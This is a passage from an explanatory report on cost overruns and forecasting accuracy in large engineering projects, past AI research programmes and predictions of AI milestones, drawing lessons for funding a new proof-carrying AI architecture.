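| Class 2, after a preliminary design | ±20% | 78% |
| Class 3, with engineering at least 30% complete | ±10% | 83% |
| Class 4, with engineering nearly complete | ±5% | 93% |

The average estimate was too low at every stage, although the planners expected their estimates to be too high as often as too low. The 49% is rough because there were only seven estimates from the research stage. These figures exclude the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and decisions to change the plant's size or product. Such outside causes accounted for only about a quarter of the total underestimate.

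*How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* instead lists design changes, increased scope and inflation as the most common explanations in reviews of large projects. The disagreement is partly about how to classify causes. If engineers discover that a plant needs an extra unit to remove impurities, many reviewers record a design change or an increase in scope, but Merrow and colleagues count it as an estimating error because the plant would not have worked without the unit.

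They also excluded estimates that managers had ordered their staff to reduce. Those estimates were even further below the final cost than the ones they replaced. The errors in the table therefore occurred without such orders, which suggests that new technology leads to low estimates even when nobody asks for them.

#### A worked prediction

Merrow and colleagues used regression, which estimates the separate effect of each of several factors, to predict the ratio of estimated to final cost. The two most important factors were the share of the estimated cost that was for commercially unproven technology and the "project definition", which they scored from 2 (complete engineering and thorough knowledge of the site) to 8 (neither). Each additional point lowered the ratio by 0.040 if the process had already worked at or near commercial scale, and by 0.064 if it was still in research and development.

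The table applies their equation to an imaginary plant at an early stage, with 60% of its estimated cost in unproven technology.

| Factor | Coefficient | Value for this plant | Effect on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 1.122 |
| Unproven technology, % of estimated cost | −0.00297 | 60 | −0.178 |
| Trouble with impurities, 0 to 5 | −0.02125 | 3 | −0.064 |
| Number of linked process steps | −0.01137 | 6 | −0.068 |
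| Completeness of the estimate, % | +0.00111 | 33 | +0.037 |
| Project definition, 2 to 8, process still in research | −0.06361 | 7 | −0.445 |
| **Predicted ratio of estimate to final cost** | | | **0.40** |

An estimate of £100 million therefore implies a final cost of about £250 million. The equation's typical error of 0.083 in either direction gives a range of roughly £205 million to £310 million.

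If the same plant used only proven technology, an equally early estimate of £100 million would grow to £134 million. If the developers first completed their research and improved the project definition from 7 to 3, a new £100 million estimate would grow to £137 million for the innovative plant and £110 million for the conventional one. Uncertainty is therefore greatest when new technology and poor definition occur together, as they do at the start of a research programme.

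The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in accuracy, but this overstates how well it would work on other plants, because Merrow and colleagues tried many possible factors and measured the fit on the same plants they had used to choose them. They advise firms to recalculate the coefficients from their own records. The published coefficients are unsuitable for AI, which has no equivalent of an impurity score. The useful finding is that a forecaster can assess the main causes of error early, by asking how much of the design is unproven and how much of it the team has worked out.

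#### Did the plants work?

According to the same study, designers normally assumed that a plant would produce at least 85% of its full capacity after six months. Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 fell short of this in their second six months. Plants with no new steps averaged 94% of capacity, and those with one or more averaged 66%.

Each new step reduced output by almost ten percentage points. The number of new steps predicted output better than their cost or their share of the plant, probably because the steps form a chain and a failure at any point can stop production. Among plants with the same number of new steps, the number of proven steps made no difference. Plants that handled solids ran at 49% of capacity, against 84% for those that handled liquids and gases. Merrow and colleagues suspected that the theory of how solids behave was much less developed, which made it hard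 to apply experience from one plant to another.

In both equations, a technology counted as proven only once it had been used commercially, even if a pilot plant had succeeded. Merrow and colleagues therefore recommend that any demonstration use equipment of full commercial size. They expect later plants to do much better than the first, provided that the designers wait for the first one to operate, learn from it and resist adding new features. Several of the plants with the longest delays had owners who had hurried through the early stages.

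### Technology maturity and the James Webb telescope

NASA rates a technology's maturity on a scale of nine readiness levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles, and at level 9, the technology has worked on a real mission. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits NASA's large projects for Congress, looks for level 6, at which a prototype has been tested in realistic conditions, before a project passes its preliminary design review.

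Mature components do not guarantee an accurate budget. The James Webb Space Telescope needed a folding mirror and a five-layer sunshield unlike anything in earlier telescopes. NASA had brought its main new technologies to technology readiness level 6 by 2007, and in 2009 it set a budget of about $5.0 billion and a launch date in 2014. The telescope launched in December 2021, seven and a half years late, and cost about $9.7 billion. In 2010, an independent panel blamed the early overruns on budgeting and management, not on the technology. Later delays came partly from mistakes in assembly and testing, including fasteners that came loose from the sunshield's cover. Engineers had to find such faults before launch because no astronaut could reach the telescope to repair it.

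The cost was 95% above the 2009 budget, but strategy+business gives an overrun of 450%. The 450% figure implies an original estimate of less than $2 billion, made when the design was much less certain. A funder considering a new AI architecture is in a similar position to the people who saw that earlier estimate.

### The projects most often cited as models for AI

People who want a large public effort on AI often cite a famous project. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes secure government data centres for testing powerful models, and compares the cost of the atomic bomb project, $24 billion in today's money, with the cost of training GPT-4. Forecasters need the planners' original estimates as well as the final cost. The table gives approximate figures for five such projects.

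| Project | Early estimate | Actual or latest cost | Planned finish | Actual or latest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $0.5 billion (1942) | $2 billion | 1943 | 1945 |
| Apollo | $20 billion (1961) | $25 billion | 1969 | 1969 |
| Large Hadron Collider | 2.6 billion Swiss francs (1995) | 3.1 billion (2001 review) | 2005 | 2008 |
| ITER | €5 billion (2006) | over €20 billion | 2016 | 2034 |
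| Human Genome Project | $3 billion (1990) | $2.7 billion | 2005 | 2003 |

Inflation accounts for part of the growth in some of these costs, but it doesn't affect the comparison for the genome project, because both figures are in 1991 dollars.

The Manhattan Project overran its cost estimate about fourfold. In 1941, a British committee predicted that material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The American programme that followed built several kinds of plant at once because nobody knew which method of producing the material would work. This saved time at great expense. In 1944, tests showed that the planned design for a plutonium bomb would fail, and the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised to develop another. Few research funders could pay for every approach at once or quadruple their budget halfway through.

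Apollo met President Kennedy's deadline of landing astronauts on the Moon before the end of the decade, and cost about 27% more than the estimate. The overrun was limited partly because James Webb, the NASA administrator, had raised his engineers' figure to about $20 billion before presenting it, which had much the same effect as an uplift for overruns. Congress also helped by letting NASA's budget rise to more than 4% of federal spending at its peak. Even so, three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967.

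Some supporters of proof-carrying AI compare the likely cost of their work with that of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The collider had a more ordinary overrun, which a 2001 review estimated at about 18% of the approved budget. CERN, the laboratory that built it, saved money by reusing the tunnel of an earlier accelerator, and most of the machine consists of long rows of similar magnets. But just over a week after the first beam in 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of the magnets. High-energy collisions did not begin until 2010.

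ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has the worst record. Its seven partners, one of them the European Union, signed the agreement in 2006, before the design was complete. They each make some of the parts, so a defect or delay in one country can hold up work that depends on it elsewhere. In the schedule published in 2024, research operations start in 2034, eighteen years later than first planned.

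The Human Genome Project finished two years early and within its budget. Reading DNA involves repeating the same task many times, so each improvement in the machines applied to all the remaining work. The teams practised on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a worm, and from 1998 they were competing with a private company, Celera. They also set a goal they could achieve, which did not require sequencing the whole genome. The 2003 sequence left out about 8%, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. Another group of researchers completed the sequence in 2022.

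All five projects survived long enough to be used as examples, though ITER is still unfinished. In 1987, the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator that would have been larger than the one at Geneva, was expected to cost $4.4 billion. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, when the expected cost had reached around $11 billion. Few people cite it as a model, and a reference class drawn from famous successes will leave out projects that reached the same stage and failed.

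### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most of these projects began with a fairly good understanding of the science. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission before the Manhattan Project began, and Apollo's engineers could calculate the path to the Moon. ITER is a partial exception, because nobody has yet sustained a fusion reaction of the kind and size it needs. By contrast, designers of proof-carrying AI do not even have an agreed formal definition of harm.

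The two RAND studies also leave out research, which would dominate a new AI programme. Marshall and Meckling excluded basic research and the first experimental tests of new ideas, and studied only the later work of turning tested ideas into equipment. Merrow and colleagues generally left research spending out of the final cost of a plant. The average cost growth of 3.4 to 5 times for ambitious weapons therefore comes from projects that had already passed the stage at which a new AI architecture begins. For that reason, a forecaster should expect larger errors for AI.

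How a project defines completion also matters. Everyone could see whether astronauts had landed and come home. The genome project allowed at most one error in 10,000 letters, which laboratories could check by reading the same DNA again. A team building an AI agent has to choose its own standard of reliability, and the agent must then meet it in changing conditions. The chemical plants are a relevant precedent because half of them fell short after their builders had finished.

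Software teams have an important advantage because they can try a change, see the result and undo it within hours. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 42 software projects in which teams that worked in short, flexible cycles exceeded their estimated effort by 9% on average, compared with 29% for teams that completed each stage before starting the next. The sample is small, and teams may have chosen flexible methods for easier projects. The thousands of IT projects whose overruns followed a power law were also software projects, so the ability to make and undo changes quickly does not prevent disastrous overruns.

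Changes to an AI system vary widely in cost and duration. Editing a verifier, a program that checks a model's answers, may take an afternoon, but training a large new model can cost millions, and testing for failures that occur once in 100,000 tasks requires a very long trial. The advantage of quick, inexpensive changes is therefore greatest for teams that add a verifier to an existing model and smallest for those that have to train a new architecture from scratch.

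Either kind of team can reduce its risk by attempting less at once. Merrow and colleagues noticed that firms often put several new steps into one plant when they could have introduced them separately. An AI team could first use its new specification language on conventional software, where other people's tools can check the results, and build the verifier only after the language works. If the combined system then failed, the team would have fewer unproven parts to check.

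## What past programmes to build new kinds of AI promised, cost and delivered

Since the 1950s, governments and companies have paid for several large programmes to build new kinds of AI. Five of the best known are American machine translation, Japan's Fifth Generation computers, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, the common-sense database Cyc and Europe's Human Brain Project. They are closer comparisons for building a new AI architecture than the weapons and chemical plants RAND studied, because their budgets had to cover research as well as construction. None reached its main goal, though only Cyc greatly exceeded its original estimate.

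### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert, the linguist behind the project, predicted that computers could be translating in important fields "five, perhaps three years hence", according to the Journal of the Franklin Institute's *Electronic Translation* (1954).

The program had a glossary of 250 Russian words and six rules for reordering words, inserting or omitting them, and choosing between meanings. The computer used numbers attached to the glossary entries to determine when to apply a rule. For example, "major general" in Russian is *gyeneral mayor*, with the words in the opposite order. When the computer found the number 110 beside *mayor*, it searched back for the number 21, found it beside *gyeneral* and printed the English words in reverse order.

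Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert expected 100 rules to be enough for 20,000 words, a vocabulary 80 times larger than the demonstration's with only about 17 times as many rules. The demonstration was weak evidence for this because the linguists had written the Russian sentences first and then worked out where to put the numbers to make each translation come out right. It did not show how well the rules would work on sentences written by other people.

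No agency set a total budget for machine translation. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation together spent about $20 million on it over ten years, according to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of a committee that advised all three. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown team tried to produce usable translations. Human editors had to correct them, and the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The Air Force ran a similar service at $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while another government office supplied better translations for $16 per 1,000 English words.

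ALPAC printed extracts from four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Russian for guinea pigs literally means "sea piglets", and one program translated it as "the maritime piglets". Two others put "onion/bow" in a list of plants because the Russian word has both meanings. The committee remarked that the sentences from 1954 were easier to read. In a test on physics papers, people who read uncorrected machine translations were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people who read human translations.

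Dostert's forecast assumed that grammar rules and a larger glossary would be enough, but choosing the right meaning often requires some understanding of the subject. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, called this a "semantic barrier". He was convinced automatic translation would be feasible one day, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would acquire the necessary knowledge.

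The agencies had also overestimated the benefit. The whole government spent only about $13 million a year on translation. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one.

By 1967, only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects (Nelson, 1967). The committee's chairman, John Pierce, wanted research on language to continue and recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on basic work with computers. This was more than the roughly $2 million a year the agencies had been spending on machine translation research. Pierce wanted some of the work done on a large scale because small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive".

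### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up an institute, ICOT, to develop computers that could reason from stored knowledge. The chairman of its main committee wrote that the computers' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being" (quoted in Gaines, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*).

The plan also gave ICOT ten years to build a prototype with about 1,000 processors that made between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences (applications of an if–then rule) a second. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) takes these figures from an account by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project. Large computers of the time made no more than 100,000 inferences a second, according to COMPUTE! (1983), so even the lower target required at least a thousandfold increase.

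The researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given that Aiko is Ben's parent, that Ben is Chie's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Chie's grandparent. ICOT planned to speed up such inferences by sharing them among many processors, but its first language, Prolog, could not express which steps could run at the same time. After studying foreign attempts to solve this, a researcher named Ueda designed a new language, which became the core of the project's software. Nobody could have scheduled this invention in 1982, but it came in time, and Furukawa calls it the most important achievement for the project's success.

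The project had no fixed total budget. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* explains that funding was to depend on results. The ministry spent about 8 billion yen on the first three years, 22 billion on the next four and 21 billion on the three after that. An eleventh year, for evaluation and improvements, cost another 3.6 billion. The total was about 54 billion yen, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts to $417 million.

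The machines built by the Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project reached 100 million inferences a second. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged that the project had met all its core targets but that its economic impact was "probably close to zero". Bibel, a German computer scientist, had shared the project's vision from the start and acknowledged that he might be biased.

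A 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, was more critical. It reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted, though it credited the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. The two verdicts differ because they refer to different goals. Bibel thought the public had mistaken a vision in the first plan for a target. That may be so, but anyone who had supported the project because of that vision had reason to be disappointed.

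ICOT had bet that computers designed specially for logic would outperform ordinary ones. Bibel conceded that ordinary computers were improving so fast that they could make up the difference before a special machine was ready. Most of ICOT's software ran only on its own machines, and a two-year follow-on project set out to adapt it to ordinary ones.

Faster inference also did not produce common sense. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983), one of the founders of AI research, expected the parallel machines to succeed because building them was straightforward engineering. He was not optimistic about common sense, which required discoveries that nobody could schedule, and on a visit to ICOT he learned that nobody was working on it. Both predictions proved right. He made them less than two years into the project by asking whether each goal needed a discovery, and a funder can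 ask the same question before spending any money.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983, partly in response to Japan. DARPA planned to spend $600 million in the first five years of a programme of about ten years. The army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the air force a "pilot's associate" to advise fighter pilots, and the navy a system for managing battles at sea.

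The plan was a pyramid, with new chips at the bottom, then parallel computers, then general software for vision, speech and reasoning, and the three military systems at the top. DARPA intended to develop all the layers at once. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount what happened in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002). The planners wanted the vehicle to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They estimated it would have to apply about 7,000 rules a second, while the expert systems of the time (programs that apply hand-written rules) managed 50 to 100.

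In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at 3 kilometres an hour. It later reached about 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows and changes in the weather still caused errors in its vision software, and DARPA gave up on the vehicle before the end of the decade.

The lower layers of the pyramid did better. The programme helped pay for parallel computers such as the Connection Machine, and for a Carnegie Mellon system that recognised continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. By 1993, DARPA had spent about $1 billion, slightly less per year than it had planned for the first five years.

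Roland and Shiman trace the failure to the connections between layers. The plan assumed that each layer would be ready when the one above needed it. But the vehicle's builders had to give demonstrations every year and could not wait for better computers and general vision software, so they adapted the technology they already had to suit their test road.

### Cyc

The Japanese project also led American companies to form a research consortium in Texas, where Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. Lenat believed that AI programs failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. Cyc's staff would write common-sense knowledge in formal logic, one statement at a time, including facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that dead people do not go shopping.

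Statements that are true in one setting may be false in another. Dracula is a vampire in fiction, for example, but vampires do not exist. Cyc therefore divides its knowledge into contexts, which can contradict one another. To answer a question, the software combines statements from the relevant contexts, using general logical inference and many faster methods for particular kinds of problem.

Lenat expected that after about ten years of manual work, Cyc would know enough to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself. In 1986, he estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the totals after four decades at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc had found some commercial uses, such as helping researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search medical records, but it still could not teach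 itself by reading.

Cyc took almost six times as much labour as Lenat estimated, and the team wrote 120 times as many statements. His estimate implied about 700 rules per person-year, and the team averaged 15,000 statements. The comparison is rough, because many of the 30 million statements are simple facts that take less time to write than a rule, but the team seems to have worked at least as fast as Lenat expected. He was wrong about how much knowledge Cyc needed before it could learn by itself, and perhaps about whether any amount would be enough. Timing how long it took to write the first thousand rules could not have corrected that error.

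### The Human Brain Project

In 2013, the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1.19 billion over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that it was possible to build a model of the human brain within a decade. The project also included brain-inspired computers and robots, which its supporters hoped would lead to new kinds of AI.

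Markram wanted to build the model from the bottom up, by measuring the shapes, electrical behaviour and connections of a sample of brain cells, inferring the missing details statistically, and simulating the result on a supercomputer. In 2015, the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme that Markram also led, published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion, almost three million times as many.

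In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the European project's management and narrow aims. Markram lost control of the project, and the new leaders concentrated on tools for other researchers. When it ended on schedule in 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases, helped develop two large computers that imitate networks of neurons, and set up an online research service called EBRAINS. It had cost about €607 million, half the amount originally planned, and had not simulated a human brain. Markram had assumed that a model with enough detail about the cells would work like a brain, but his critics replied that nobody yet knew which details mattered.

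### Missing the goal without overspending

| Programme | Main promise | Planned cost and time | Actual cost and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Useful translations of technical texts | No total budget; 3 to 5 years | $20 million; about 10 years | Translations that editors had to correct |
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason from knowledge | Budget dependent on results; 10 years | 54 billion yen; 11 years | Fast parallel machines that industry did not adopt |
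| Strategic Computing | Self-driving vehicle, pilot's adviser, battle management | $600 million for the first 5 years; about 10 years in all | About $1 billion; 10 years | Better parallel computers and speech recognition, but no vehicle in service |
| Cyc | Common sense, then learning by reading | 350 person-years; about 10 years | About 2,000 person-years; about 40 years | A large database with some commercial uses |
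| Human Brain Project | A simulated human brain | €1.19 billion; 10 years | €607 million; 10 years | Brain atlases, new computers and research tools |

Most of these programmes did well by the usual measures, cost and schedule overrun. The Human Brain Project cost 49% less than planned and finished on time. The Fifth Generation took 10% longer than planned and had no fixed budget. The average road in Flyvbjerg's data cost 20% more than its estimate, so a forecaster who looked only at overruns might conclude that a new kind of AI is a safer investment than a road.

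Overruns are a misleading measure here because research and construction fail in different ways. A half-built bridge is useless, so its owner usually keeps paying until it can carry traffic, and any difficulty adds to the cost. A research programme in difficulty can stop when the money runs out or switch to an easier goal, and still have papers and software to show for it. Cyc is the exception, because Lenat kept the project going without changing its goal, and its overrun in person-years reached about 470%.

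A forecaster therefore has to write down what each programme promised at the start and check whether it delivered that. None of the five did, but five is a small sample. Even if each programme had a 45% chance of success, all five would fail about one time in twenty. The sample is also biased, because people remember these programmes partly for being large and disappointing. The Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing and Cyc also began within three years of one another and all relied heavily on hand-written rules, so they do not count as three independent failures.

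The promises may be inflated, because research teams can win money by overstating what they will achieve, just as planners who compete for money sometimes understate costs. Inflated promises are harder to detect afterwards than low cost estimates, because a cost estimate is a number, while people can dispute what a team meant by promising intelligent computers.

Some of the goals were achievable. Hundreds of millions of people now use machine translation, and large language models can answer many of the everyday questions that Lenat had in mind. But good translation took about sixty years instead of five. Both advances came from neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, an approach that neither the 1950s translation researchers nor Lenat had planned to use.

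### AlexNet and the transformer

Two of the most important steps towards those networks came from small teams. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Their neural network, AlexNet, learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures to detect simple features such as edges and combine them into larger shapes. They trained it in about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Within a few years, neural networks dominated computer vision research.

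In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They tested it mainly on machine translation. The leading translation networks then processed a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow. A transformer processes all the words together and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give to every other word. The largest version trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat earlier systems at translating English into German and French. Neither AlexNet nor the transformer came from a large programme with a deadline.

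The low cost of the final experiments excludes much of the earlier work and spending they relied on. Fei-Fei Li's team had spent years building the ImageNet collection, with almost 50,000 online workers labelling the pictures. The video games industry had paid for much of the development of graphics chips, and Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s. The transformer team had access to Google's computers and research staff. ImageNet was itself a large planned project, but labelling pictures is the kind of repetitive work that planners can estimate well.

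One possible lesson is that planning fails when a goal depends on a discovery. McCarthy made this argument at the start of the Fifth Generation project. Apollo's managers could cut everything outside their plan because they could see from the start how to reach the Moon. McCarthy wrote that doing the same in AI would be disastrous because nobody can predict which research will matter. A programme that made such cuts in 1983 might well have dropped neural networks. A funder who accepts this view would let researchers propose their own goals, make many small grants and stop asking for completion dates.

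We may also be remembering only the winners. Many other small teams had new ideas in the same years, and most of their work has had far less influence. The conference that published the transformer accepted about 680 papers that year. If each one cost $500,000 in salaries and computing, a figure invented for illustration, together they cost $340 million, not much less than the Fifth Generation. A funder who had picked one at random would have had a 1 in 680 chance of backing the transformer. Many of the other papers were useful too, but the cost of a success should still include the cost of the failures. On this reading, AlexNet and the transformer do not show that small grants work better than large programmes, and a funder who prefers small grants needs enough money for hundreds of them.

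Some AI projects have met their deadlines. In 2007, IBM gave a team of about 15 people three to five years to build a computer that could win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The system, Watson, beat two former champions in 2011. The team had a precise goal, set by the rules of the quiz, and relied mainly on combining and improving known techniques.

Nobody has complete enough records of small AI projects to show which reading is more accurate. But the successful parts of the large programmes, such as the Japanese inference machines and the European brain atlases, depended more on engineering and systematic work than on finding a missing theory. That fits McCarthy's distinction better than a contrast between large and small projects.

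For proof-carrying AI, a funder could set an ordinary budget and deadline for the testing equipment and the parts of the verifier that use known methods. Several small teams could work on a formal definition of harm without promising a date. The funder could hold back the money for a full system until one of their definitions works on examples chosen by other people, a test that the Georgetown demonstration did not include.

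## How predictions of AI milestones have turned out

Few large AI programmes have been completed. But since the 1950s researchers have published hundreds of predictions about what computers would be able to do by a given date, and many of those dates have passed. The best-known early predictions were much too optimistic. Over the past ten years, forecasters have more often been too pessimistic, at least about mathematics, language and code.

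### From Dartmouth to Deep Blue

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for a two-month study by ten people. Most of the money was for salaries, and $550 was for contingencies, about 4% of the other costs. (The listed items add up to $13,000.) The foundation gave $7,500, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

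The Dartmouth proposal predicted "a significant advance" in one summer on one or more of a list of problems that included language, abstract concepts and machines that improve themselves. People often misremember it as a promise to solve AI in that time. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four proposers, wrote that it was unclear "how many years or generations" it would take to program a computer to be original. We can't tell whether the forecast came true, because nobody defined a significant advance.

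Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who also attended the Dartmouth meeting, made more definite predictions in a 1957 lecture, published the next year: within ten years, a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reproduces the predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the lecture. In a 1998 email, which appears in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right that a computer would beat the champion, but anyone who had budgeted for ten years would have needed money for another thirty.

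By the 1990s, chess had become easier to forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would beat the world champion in 1997. Their textbook came out in 1995, so they were looking only two years ahead. They also had an agreed numerical measure and thirty years of data, both of which a team designing a new AI architecture lacks.

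### How widespread was the early optimism?

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many early predictions to their original sources. He concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have exaggerated it. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one careless error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". The hype of the early 1980s, when Japan's Fifth Generation project began, was mostly about specialised commercial programs rather than human-level AI.

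A 1972 survey gives a fairer picture of opinion at the time. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% after more than 50 years. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so the largest group was right.

The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in predicting a cost as well as a date. In 1962, he guessed that a machine capable of taking over scientific research would arrive in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970, he had moved the date to 1994, plus or minus ten years. John McCarthy was more cautious in 1977, when he said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take between five and 500 years. That range is too wide to budget with, but McCarthy attributed most of the uncertainty to the discoveries, as he did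 when he reviewed the Japanese project a few years later.

### Collections of predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. These results give some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support another popular theory, that researchers expect AI to arrive just before they die.

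Most of the dates in the database had not yet passed, so it could show that experts disagreed, sometimes by fifty years, but not which were right. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a later version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s and one series of interviews. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and survey results from that version, which left 65 predictions. All six from before 1980 were more optimistic than the median, which had a 1.6% probability of happening by chance. Public predictions also tended to be about a decade earlier than the answers similar people gave in surveys, perhaps because people with exciting views are more eager to announce them. Funders may want to allow for this difference when a date comes from a speech or a pitch.

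Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", meaning progress through hard work and money, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. People can estimate grind fairly well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. Nobody in 2012 had good grounds for predicting that year, so the proof does not refute them. But it suggests that the boundary between grind and insight can move, because AI may turn some problems that once needed insight into problems that mainly need computing power.

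### Surveys and the effect of wording

Surveys avoid some of these weaknesses by asking many researchers the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. Each gave three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

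When they asked other respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 122 years. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and still found a gap of about 70 years between the two forecasts (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

The 2023 survey also varied how it asked about dates, which matters more to funders. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. For the question about tasks, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording produces better forecasts, so they average the two. A team asked "When will you have an even chance of finishing?" may therefore give half the duration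 implied by its answer to "How likely are you to finish within ten years?", so funders should ask both questions.

Wording can have much larger effects when the probabilities are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute on the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events.

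The researchers' forecasts barely changed for six years and then moved suddenly, so the earlier agreement between surveys was not a reliable sign of accuracy. In the 2016 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) reports a date of 2060 from a 2019 survey, and the date was also 2060 in the 2022 survey. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved up to 2047.

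#### Scoring the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. Levermore (2023) judged that ten had happened by February 2023, while the experts' probabilities implied about nine. The experts' Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), was 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts would have done worse if all their predicted waiting times had been 1.5 times longer or shorter.

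The experts made errors in both directions on individual milestones, even though their forecast of the total looks good. By their median dates, eight milestones should have arrived by early 2023, but only four had, and the other four were three video-game tasks and folding laundry. Six others came early, including writing good Python code and transcribing speech, which the experts had expected in about 2026. A forecaster who gave every milestone the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. Levermore's method of rounding the experts' probabilities down was somewhat unfair to them, but they clearly knew more about the overall pace than about which tasks would come first.

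### When forecasts became too late

Progress in the board game Go was an early sign that AI milestones had begun to arrive sooner than predicted. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional on equal terms. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later, in March 2016.

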